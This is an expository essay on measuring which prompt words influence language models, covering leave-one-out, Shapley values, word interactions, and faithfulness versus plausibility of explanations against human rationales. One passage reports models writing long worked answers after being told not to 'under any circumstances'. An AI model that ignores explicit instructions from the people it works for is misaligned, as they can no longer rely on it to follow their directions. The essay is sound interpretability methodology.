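The test with 80 people comes closest to supporting the claim that people are usually wrong. It had the most participants, asked about the model and did not select questions for their difficulty. Its participants were wrong 71% of the time, but this figure depends on the number of options. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time with the test's four options and 50% of the time with two. Participants therefore did little better than chance, which is a more useful finding than the error rate. It applies to two models solving school arithmetic.

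### Asking models about their own prompts

Some newer tests measure whether models, rather than people, can identify the influential parts of ordinary prompts. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) divides a prompt into three parts and asks a model which part most affects its answer. The researchers then remove each part in turn and count how often the answer changes.

In one of their prompts, Kalinda and her mother are doing a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda adds four pieces a minute and her mother adds half as many, so together they need an hour. The prompt then includes an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. The model did not follow this instruction and answered 1 in all five attempts, though many readers would probably expect the instruction to determine the answer.

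The numbers in the problem had a measured influence of only 20%, although they seem even more important, since nobody can calculate the time without them. When the researchers removed the size of the puzzle and the two speeds, the model still gave the answer "1" in four out of five attempts. It may have guessed, because one hour is a natural answer to a question about hours, or it may have seen a similar problem in training.

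That measurement is rough, because one different answer in five attempts accounts for the whole 20%. The part with the highest rate of changed answers counts as the correct choice, so a single answer could decide which part that is. Someone who picked a different part might still be right about what would happen over 100 attempts.

In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), models receive a question with several pieces of information and state which pieces they relied on. To check these statements, the researchers remove one piece at a time and collect four new answers. Roughly, a piece counts as influential if the model gives the answer the piece supports and usually stops giving that answer when the piece is missing.

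Under this definition, a piece of information that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence. Suppose two documents both say that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model answers 1932. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither counts as influential. A person who said that the model had used the first document would be marked wrong, even if the model had drawn on it. The researchers acknowledge that their test measures whether the answer depends on a piece of information, not whether the model relied on it internally.

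## Why a small measured effect can mislead

If deleting a word changes the output little, this may show only that the model can produce a similar output without it, as with the two documents about the bridge. People often conclude instead that the model ignored the word.

### When either word is enough

Suppose a system prompt includes the instruction "answer briefly and concisely", and either adverb alone is enough to make the model's answers short. A short answer scores 1 and a long one scores 0.

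In the opposite case, the model needs both words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. We can score the model 1 if it understands the idiom and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that neither "green" nor "hand" is enough alone.

| Words present | "briefly", "concisely" | "green", "hand" |
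|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out gives "briefly" and "concisely" a score of 1 − 1 = 0 each, yet removing both changes the output by 1 − 0 = 1. It gives "green" and "hand" a score of 1 − 0 = 1 each. These two scores add up to 2, although removing both words changes the output by only 1.

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, always add up to the total effect. A word's Shapley value is how much the output changes when that word is added, averaged over every order in which the words can be added, starting with neither. If "briefly" comes first, it adds 1 and "concisely" adds 0. If "concisely" comes first, "briefly" adds 0, so the average for "briefly" is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and "concisely" gets the same. With "green" and "hand", whichever word comes second adds 1, so each again gets 1/2.

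For a prompt with a set *N* of *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *S* is a set of other words, |*S*| is the number of words in it and *v* is the output when only the words in brackets are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. The words of a 20-word prompt can be combined in more than a million ways, so in practice researchers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample.

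All four words in the table have a Shapley value of 1/2, so a prompt writer can't learn from these values that "briefly" is safe to delete and "green" is not. Leave-one-out scores do show this difference, but someone who deletes every word with a score of zero will delete both adverbs and get long answers.

Leave-one-out can also understate the effect of units larger than words. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system of several models working together. In one case, a reference calculation credited one model with 3.0 and another with 11.0, while leave-one-out gave them 0 and 8.0. When every model had a duplicate, leave-one-out gave all of them zero, because the duplicate could always do the removed model's work.

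### Whether a duplicate deserves credit

Some researchers think a duplicate should score zero. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each part of a prompt by the information about the output that only that part provides. They want to keep repetition from making a statement look more important, or making one source look like several that agree.

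They compare the problem to asking for directions to a café. One person says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. If the traveller turns left, they argue, the first person should get the credit and the second almost none. But when two parts are exact duplicates, their definition gives both zero credit, so the left turn has no explanation.

Another of their examples is a safety instruction that appears five times. They say its importance should be the same however often it appears. But under their definition, a single copy that affects the output gets a positive score, while five copies get zero each. An auditor could take those zeros to mean that the instruction has no effect.

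Philosophers have long discussed the same difficulty, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows one of their examples. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered it, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke the bottle.

Mueller, writing about the internal components of models, recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive as well as switching it off where it is active. The equivalent for words is to add "briefly" to a prompt that contains neither adverb. In the example, this changes the output from 0 to 1, revealing the influence that deletion missed.

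Complete redundancy may be rare. Mueller notes that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each still makes a measurable difference. If words behave similarly, deleting "briefly" would make short answers slightly less likely even if "concisely" remains in the prompt. An experimenter might detect this by reading the model's probabilities, but probably not by only checking whether the answers are short.

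### Instructions the model follows anyway

An instruction can also be redundant because the model already does what it requests, as when "Let's think step by step" is given to a model that reasons without being asked. Ariel and colleagues compare the problem to a trial in which the control group also gets the treatment. When they asked the commercial flagship model for only the answer, it still wrote a long answer to 79% of the competition problems. If those long answers were already about as good as reasoned ones, the instruction could help only with the other 21%. Multiplying the 16.0-point gain over cut-off answers by 0.21 gives 3.4 points, close to the measured gain of 2.7.

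Telling a model not to show its working only partly prevents it. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show any working "under any circumstances", and the models still wrote long answers about a third of the time.

A model's habit of reasoning unasked can even reverse the sign of an effect. Ariel and colleagues added five solved examples that gave only the answers to GSM8K problems. When the models could write as much as they liked, the examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on average. When the experimenters cut the answers short, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples were therefore useful in themselves, but they discouraged the models from reasoning unasked, which was more useful. They reduced the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%.

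### Interactions between words

Leave-one-out and Shapley values both give one number per word, but in the table the important fact is how the two words combine. For words *a* and *b*, their interaction is

$$I_{ab} = v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

where ∅ means that neither word is present. For "briefly" and "concisely" it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for "green" and "hand" it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative value here means that the words duplicate each other, and a positive one that they need each other.

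A word's leave-one-out score is the sum of its effect alone and all its interactions with other words. "Briefly" has an effect of 1 alone and an interaction of −1 with "concisely". These cancel, giving it a misleading score of zero.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues acknowledge that their ZIP score leaves out dependencies between words because it tests one word at a time. Qin and colleagues calculated the interactions among all combinations of words in multiple-choice questions to explain why trivial changes to a prompt can change the answer.

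One question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the text around the question made a model switch its answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only changed from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, so that combination no longer supported the right answer.

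Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strongest interactions between words reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. A change in formatting can therefore alter how the words of a question combine without affecting the answer, and an experimenter who records only the answer will miss this effect.

Qin and colleagues applied the method to 50 open models. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt included a solved example. They were also more stable in models that use all their parameters for every token than in those that use only some. Most of the increase in stability came from interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable.

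Some of that instability may come from the arithmetic. An interaction among eight words combines 256 outputs, half added and half subtracted, so small changes in each can produce a large change in the total. The interactions add up exactly to the model's output, but this is not evidence about the model, because any set of outputs can be split up this way. A better argument is that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the outputs closely, but most of those outputs came from questions with many words masked, which the model would rarely see in normal use.

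### Why easy tasks make words look idle

If a model gets a problem right under any instruction, every word of the instruction will look unimportant. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy with "Let's think step-by-step" and the highest ZIP score of any word in that prompt, both from the experiments by Gohari Sadr and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the accuracy.

| Problems | Accuracy | Highest ZIP score | Maximum score if edits don't change accuracy |
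|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT | 68.26% | 28.44 | 63.48 |
| GSM8K | 91.59% | 5.83 | 16.82 |
| BIG-bench | 96.93% | 3.80 | 6.14 |

If an edit leaves accuracy unchanged, the share of answers it can change is at most twice the share of wrong answers. As with T0++ and its two templates, the answers differ most when the two sets of errors don't overlap. On BIG-bench, a score of 28 would be possible only if the edit made the model much less accurate.

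Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions have more impact on harder tasks. The correlation between accuracy and score is −0.99 for this prompt, but it is based on three sets of problems and has a p-value of 0.064. As a share of the maximum, however, the BIG-bench score is the highest of the three, at 62%, compared with 45% for AQUA-RAT and 35% for GSM8K. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the scale, though these shares aren't a better measure of influence, since answers also change when the same prompt is repeated.

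A word with a constant influence on the model will look weaker on an easy task. Suppose that including a word always multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7. If the model's accuracy without the word is 50%, the word raises it to 73%, a gain of 23 points. If the accuracy without the word is 99%, the word raises it to 99.6%, a gain of 0.6 points. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit.

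The same pattern appears in models' written reasoning. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and counted how often the models reached their original answer. They called a step consequential if it clearly changed the probability of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, nearly every response contained at least one consequential step. A smaller share of responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH-500 problems did.

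Du and colleagues point out that a step can have no effect either because it contains nothing useful or because the model would have reached the same answer without it. The measurement is the same in both cases.

More capable models are more often in the second situation. When Du and colleagues turned on Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode, the share of responses in which the model was more likely right than wrong at every step rose from 24% to 61%. As models improve, more of the words in their prompts and reasoning will probably appear to have no effect on any fixed set of problems.

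### What the experimenter records

A word may have no effect on accuracy and still change the length, tone or cost of an answer, so checking answers only for mistakes would miss its effect. According to *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), GPT-4 wrote an average of more than 14 extra tokens when prompts were not polite. The extra tokens cost less than two hundredths of a cent per prompt, but the paper estimates the total at $369,000 a day across all requests to OpenAI's programming interface.

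Even when the outcome is accuracy, the size of the effect depends on how correct answers are counted. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions 100 times each. When they removed an instruction about how to format the answer, the share of questions the model got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right at least 51 times fell by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The instruction would therefore matter to a company that can't tolerate mistakes, but one that takes a majority vote over many answers could leave it out.

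Meincke and colleagues also found large opposite effects on individual questions that nearly cancelled out on average. They compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's overall performance was about the same with both. On one question its accuracy was 61 points higher with one wording, and on another it was 63 points higher with the other.

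With 198 questions, some differences will appear by chance, and Meincke and colleagues did not correct for this. But of the 20 differences they list, 17 would remain significant after a strict correction. A more serious concern is that the 100 runs may not have been independent. The temperature was zero, so the variation probably came from sources such as the load on the server, which may have affected runs made close together in the same way. Alternating the two wordings, or repeating the experiment on another day, would show whether each wording still does better on the same questions.

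If they do, the wording clearly influences the model, even though it is useless as general advice.

### Prompts that no longer look like text

Deleting words can also produce prompts so strange that the model's response is poor evidence of how it handles normal ones. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from a question one at a time, least important first, for as long as the model kept giving the same answer. They used small models built for single tasks, which predate today's language models.

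Feng and colleagues gave a model a passage about Nikola Tesla, who took $100,000 from John Jacob Astor and used it for experiments in Colorado Springs. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they cut the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

On this reading task, the shortened questions averaged 2.27 words. People who tried to answer them scored 31.72 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer, compared with 80.58 for people who saw the full questions. When people had to choose between these shortened questions and ones with words deleted at random, they were almost evenly split.

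We can't conclude that "did" was the word the model relied on in the full question, because the model still had the passage and had to choose some phrase from it. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the model's training hadn't taught it to be unsure when a question made no sense. After they trained it to be unsure about shortened questions, an average of 4.97 words remained, and its accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same.

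Another question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The passage described where two teams had practised, so a reader needs the team's name to answer. But the procedure deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model made too little use of the name. If so, the low score is accurate and the fault is in the model.

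Another possibility is that the model uses the name when it is there and happens to answer "Broncos" when it isn't. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", the other team, would help test this, because a model that uses the name should then change its answer.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examined what is wrong with inputs with words deleted. Earlier critics had argued that when a model does worse after a deletion, nobody can tell whether it lacked the deleted information or was confused by the strange text. Hase and colleagues reply that for one particular trained model, the cause is clearly the experimenter's change to the input.

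Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output also depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to initialise the model. They imagine a model that has learned to classify single words as positive or negative. An experimenter measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol and comparing the two outputs. The model has never learned anything about the symbol, so one of the two outputs is more or less arbitrary.

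Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words from film reviews and sentence pairs, using two older models, BERT and RoBERTa. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the input was less strange to the model. Replacing words with a mask symbol or blocking the model's attention to them reduced accuracy the least. For RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words was up to 4.72 points worse than the best method. Filling the gaps with plausible words and averaging over the results was often more than 10 points worse, although it produces the most natural text. The new words may have changed the meaning. If "superb" becomes "awful", the review still reads well but no longer supports the same answer.

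Training the models on inputs with missing words raised their accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between methods. It also lowered their accuracy on normal inputs by an average of 0.7 points. This is a good solution for a developer who can train the model people will use, but anyone else would be explaining a different model from the one they wanted to understand.

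Similar concerns remain for current language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes a test that blanks out tokens at random, with a probability that depends on their importance scores. This avoids a sharp cut-off between words kept and words removed, but it still sets the model's representation of some tokens to zero. In tests on BERT by Hase and colleagues, doing so was up to 10.45 points worse than using a mask symbol.

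Replacing a word with another natural word avoids strange text, but the result depends on the substitute, as with the "3" in the apple problem. If "briefly" becomes "thoroughly", the prompt contradicts itself because "concisely" is still there. Replacement also doesn't solve the problems of easy tasks or of averages in which opposite effects cancel. It is most informative when the new word changes the correct answer, as "Panthers" does, and nothing else in the prompt points to the original answer.

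### Disagreements that remain

These objections apply to the claim that a model did not use a word, but not to predictions about what happens when the word is removed. The 80 people who judged models' reasoning were making such predictions. Redundancy explains some of their mistakes, as in the sheep problem, but they were still wrong about the effect of removal, so their near-chance score remains valid.

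Other apparent mistakes largely disappear once we recognise that a word can influence a model even if the model doesn't need it. In the deletion tests by Raiyan and colleagues, a reader who thinks the word "superb" in a film review influenced o3-mini could be right even though the model didn't need the word. Someone who thinks a recent model responds to "step by step" may also be right even if deleting the phrase changes little, because the model may reason that way without it.

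Webson and colleagues tested misleading instructions. In one template, T0++ ignored a question in normal English, although following it would have given the opposite answers. Redundancy and unnatural text cannot explain this result, so a reader who expected the model to follow the question would have been wrong. The case is small and the model is old, but this is the right design for testing whether a model uses an instruction.

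The finding that "please" hardly matters also holds, but only for the labels the models chose. Li and colleagues compared full sets of 100 answers for each text, which makes it less likely that opposite effects cancelled out. They recorded nothing but the labels, so "please" could still affect the length or tone of a longer answer.

Redundancy and easy tasks can hide a word's influence, but they can't explain a large measured effect from a word that people dismiss, as when deleting "and" changed a model's next word. The deletion left unnatural text, and the broken grammar may have caused the change. Jiang and colleagues usually found the same top word when they blanked out a word's representation instead of deleting it, but that edit is unnatural too. Replacing "and" with "as well as" wherever it fits would show whether the word itself matters or only the gap left by deleting it.

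## Human ratings as a benchmark for explanations

Measuring a word's influence takes many runs of a model, and the results can mislead. Comparing an attribution method with human rationales looks easier, because researchers have already collected many of them. In e-SNLI alone, annotators highlighted words in more than half a million sentence pairs.

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical comparison, in which three attribution methods scored the words in "used to be my favorite", part of a customer review. The developers of one method argued that theirs was better because only it marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a person would. But an attribution method is meant to explain a particular model, and that model may not have treated "used to be" as negative, even though few readers would disagree that it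 is.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Comparing explanations with human ratings mixes up two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes it as an account of the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

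Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need one. The tests also should not rely on correct answers provided by people, since a good explanation method must explain the model's mistakes too.

They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. Every explanation simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

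### How ERASER scores an explanation

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets with human rationales into one benchmark. It measures how well an explanation agrees with the human rationale and, separately, how the highlighted words affect the model.

For agreement, let *E* be the words that the explanation highlights and *H* the words that people highlighted. Precision is the share of *E* that is also in *H*, and recall is the share of *H* that is also in *E*. The F1 score combines them:

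$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E| + |H|}$$

The score is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they share no words. ERASER also has a more forgiving score for phrases, which counts two highlights as a match if the words they share make up more than half of all the words in either highlight. If a person marks "never dull" and the explanation marks "is never dull", they share two of three words, so the highlights match.

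Some methods give every word a score instead of selecting a few. For these, ERASER uses the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the words people marked have the highest scores.

To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highlighted words, or keep only those words, and run the model again:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

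$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

Here *x* is the full text, *r* is the highlighted part, *x* \ *r* is the text without it, and *ŷ* is the model's answer to the full text. If the model relied on the highlighted words, removing them should make it much less confident in *ŷ*, so comprehensiveness should be high. If those words are enough, the model should be about as confident with them alone, so sufficiency should be close to zero.

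The table shows results for two attribution methods and a random ranking of the words. Attention uses the model's attention weights. LIME removes many combinations of words and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Comprehensiveness is averaged over removals of 1% to 50% of the text, starting with the highest-ranked words.

| Dataset | AUPRC: attention | AUPRC: LIME | AUPRC: random | Compr.: attention | Compr.: LIME | Compr.: random |
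|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. On CoS-E, LIME agreed with people less than a random ranking did, although removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence about three times as much as removing random words. On MultiRC, attention agreed with people better than LIME did, but removing the words it ranked highest lowered the model's confidence hardly more than removing random words.

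DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales measures plausibility and does not establish which words the model relied on. A high F1 or AUPRC against human rationales is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

### The case against overlap as a test of faithfulness

The argument has three premises:

1. Human rationales record the words that people regard as evidence for the correct answer.
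2. A model can reach its answer by using other words.
3. A faithful explanation identifies the words the model used.

If human ratings are treated as the correct answer, an explanation that highlights the words people would choose will score well even when the model used different words. In those cases, a faithful explanation will score badly.

If two models give the same answer to the same text for different reasons, faithful explanations of them must differ. But both explanations are compared with the same human rationale, so if both match it perfectly, at least one is wrong about its model.

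Suppose that a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Most of the positive reviews in its training data came from a website where every review starts with "Seen in" and the name of a town, and the model has learned to rely on those two words. It now labels this invented review as positive:

> Seen in Leeds: the acting is superb and the film is never dull.

A person marks "superb", "never" and "dull". The table compares two explanations, using invented probabilities.

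| | Highlights "acting", "superb", "never" | Highlights "Seen", "in" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with the human rationale | 0.67 | 0 |
| Probability of "positive", full review | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Probability without the highlighted words | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Probability with only the highlighted words | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.03 |

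The explanation that is wrong about the model shares two words with the person's choices, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67. The correct explanation scores 0, below the average of 0.18 for two words picked at random. A developer who trusted F1 would choose the wrong explanation and miss the fault. The model might then label "Seen in Leeds: the acting is dreadful" as positive.

### Testing the premises

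The first premise is safe to assume for most datasets, and the rules given to annotators often make rationales even less suitable for describing a model. In e-SNLI, a pair of sentences is neutral if the first neither supports nor contradicts the second, and annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence of such pairs. But a model has to compare both sentences to recognise that a pair is neutral, so an explanation that faithfully showed this comparison would be penalised for every word it highlighted in the first.

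Human rationales may not show what the annotators themselves relied on. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people can give convincing reasons for a choice after an experimenter has secretly changed its outcome.

Ju and colleagues tested the second premise with RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages. BERT, trained on complete questions, answered 65.7% correctly. They then replaced each question with an empty string, leaving the passage and the four possible answers. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of all cases and in 68.4% of those it had got right. It therefore got at least 44.9% right without seeing the questions, compared with 25% for guessing.

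People usually need the question to find the answer, so Ju and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation of this model may not match human rationales. The experiment shows that a model can often reach the right answer without information that people would consider essential. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions when it had them, because the passage and the options may have been enough without them.

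The third premise follows from the definition of faithfulness, although "used" can mean different things. Wang and Wang (2022) give an example in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*. Their model recognises handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixels, so they could calculate each pixel's exact contribution. They scored this explanation by how often the pixel with the largest contribution was inside a box around the digit, and the score was 100%. Then they changed the weights so that a pixel in the top left corner contributed most for every digit. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the score fell to 0%, even though the explanation was still exact.

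The corner pixel raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so it could not affect which digit the model chose. An explanation of why the model chose 7 instead of 1 could reasonably leave it out. The example shows that overlap can penalise an exact account of how a model calculates a score, but it is weaker evidence about explanations of a choice.

Ju and colleagues accept that agreement with people has some value. Many attribution methods use no human annotations, so any resemblance between their scores and human rationales may well come from the model. It is therefore reasonable to treat agreement as weak evidence that the model used those words. Disagreement doesn't show that the scores are wrong, because the model may have used different evidence from people. The argument also fails if a method would favour the same words whatever the model did. Wang and Wang make this point about images,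 where a program that only detects edges can score well because it highlights objects, although it has no connection with the model.

### Do accurate models use the same evidence as people?

The model in the film example is badly flawed. One might object that a model that is nearly always right must use the evidence people highlight, because that evidence makes its answers right.

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this by treating human rationales as explanations of models. They used six datasets, four of them from ERASER, and models ranging from simple statistical classifiers to RoBERTa. Their formulas limit both measures to between 0 and 1 and reverse sufficiency so that higher is better:

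$$\text{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)\big)$$

Human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for the simple classifiers on five of the six datasets, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model overall. This suggests that accurate models do not always rely on the same evidence as people.

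The comprehensiveness results suggest the opposite. Removing the words people had marked lowered RoBERTa's confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, but had little effect on the simple classifiers. RoBERTa, the more accurate model, therefore depended more on the marked words, though it also needed other parts of the text. Its low sufficiency may also arise because it had learned from complete texts and may respond unpredictably to a few isolated words.

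Carton and colleagues' measurements during training provide a better answer to the objection. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales kept changing, sometimes by a lot. Versions of a model with almost the same accuracy can therefore depend on human rationales to different degrees, so accuracy alone can't show how much a model relies on them.

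Carton and colleagues also found cases where the rationale or the measure was at fault:

- One text described the album *No Way Out*, and the model had to check a claim about its release year. The annotators left out the album's title, and sufficiency was only 0.005.
- In an abusive comment, annotators marked one insult and missed another. Removing the marked insult changed the model's confidence by 0.001, because the other was enough.
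- A friendly comment had no marked words, because the annotators were looking for personal attacks. The empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model assumes that a comment is harmless when it sees no text at all.

To correct for such default answers, they compare each result with what happens when the model gets an empty text. The null difference, *N*, is the drop in confidence between the full text and the empty one. With it, their normalised measures simplify to

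$$\text{NormSuff} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)\big)}{N}, \qquad \text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}}{N}$$

After this correction, an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0, and the rationales for harmless comments are barely more informative than no text.

The marked words can still be good evidence for the task. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the human rationales alone, it did better on rationale-only texts than the original model in four of the six datasets. In three of those four, it also beat a model trained and tested on the full texts. The improvement over the original model was clearest on e-SNLI, where the annotation rules may have helped. If the first sentence has no highlighted words, the pair must be neutral, so a model could learn the answer from where the highlights are.

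Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers can't simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. An accurate model will often use some of the words people mark, but nobody can tell from its accuracy which other words it uses, or how much each one matters.

### Asking the model to highlight words

A language model can be prompted to give a rationale. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares these rationales with attribution scores from attention and from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the model's representation of each word. The study used 300 pairs from e-SNLI and about 100 short biographies of medical workers, in which annotators had marked the words that revealed the person's occupation.

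Prompted rationales generally matched people's choices better than attribution methods did. When both methods could choose as many words as the annotators had, Llama-3-8B's prompted rationales for the biographies had an F1 of 58.9, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best attribution method scored 39.5 and random words scored 22. On e-SNLI, the two approaches scored almost the same for this model, at 44.7 and 44.8.

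In one real case, Llama-2-7B's overlap with human ratings was misleading. On e-SNLI, its prompted rationales reached an F1 of 50.9, compared with 27 for random words. But before extra training, the model gave almost every example the same label, and masking every word of both sentences changed only 0.34% of its labels. It could identify many of the words that people considered important, even though its answers hardly depended on them.

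The model received the correct label before choosing its rationale, so it wasn't explaining its own answer. This helps account for the high F1, but an overlap benchmark would still have given the rationale a high score. Attention scores for the same model reached 48.7, so a method that uses no human annotations can also match human judgements when the input has almost no effect on the model's choice.

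Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the three open models on each task and tested faithfulness by masking the highlighted words. The table shows how often masking changed the label. The first row gives the best result from three attribution methods, and the second gives the best result from two prompts.

| Words masked | e-SNLI: Mistral-7B | e-SNLI: Llama-2-7B | e-SNLI: Llama-3-8B | Biographies: Mistral-7B | Biographies: Llama-2-7B | Biographies: Llama-3-8B |
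|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 52.7% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 20.4% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| Best prompted rationale | 40.3% | 55.0% | 50.7% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| Human rationale | 49.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 24.1% |
| Random words | 32.7% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 9.7% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| All words | 66.3% | 63.0% | 77.3% | 84.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |

Attribution methods did better than prompting in five of the six cases, although the differences on the biographies are too small to mean much. The prompted rationales were at a disadvantage because the models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the text.

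The human rationales explained these models better than the models' own prompted rationales in every case, and better than the best attribution method in four. This is the best evidence in favour of human ratings. The models had just learned the tasks from correct labels, which probably made them rely more on the evidence people use.

The evidence for the human rationales came from masking the highlighted words and running the models. On e-SNLI, masking them changed only 2% of Llama-2-7B's labels before the extra training and 60% afterwards. The rationales were the same both times, so nobody could have known from the highlights alone when they would be a good guide to which words influenced the model.

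### If newer models agree more with people

GPT-4 Turbo, the most capable model that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, also matched people best, with top scores of 55.8 on e-SNLI and 59.3 on the biographies. Today's models are much more capable and would probably score higher. The case against overlap may therefore seem to apply only to old models.

But GPT-4 Turbo's scores are for prompted rationales, so they measure how well the model can pick the words that people would pick. A model could do this very well without relying on those words itself.

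A series of removal tests would be better evidence if it showed newer models depending more and more on the words people mark. Human rationales would then be a sensible first guess about which words matter to a new model on similar tasks, and it would make sense to test those words first when only a few runs are possible.

Even if a model usually relied on the same words as people, that would not justify using overlap with human highlights to choose between attribution methods. Suppose a model assessing loan applications uses the same words as people in 95 cases out of 100, and only the applicant's postcode in the other five. A method that copies the human highlights has an average F1 of 1 against them. A perfectly faithful method scores 1 in 95 cases and 0 in five, so its average is 0.95. The benchmark ranks the copying method first, although that method misses all five cases that an auditor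 needs to find. If the model used only the postcode in one case out of 100, the gap would shrink to 0.01, but the ranking would still be wrong.

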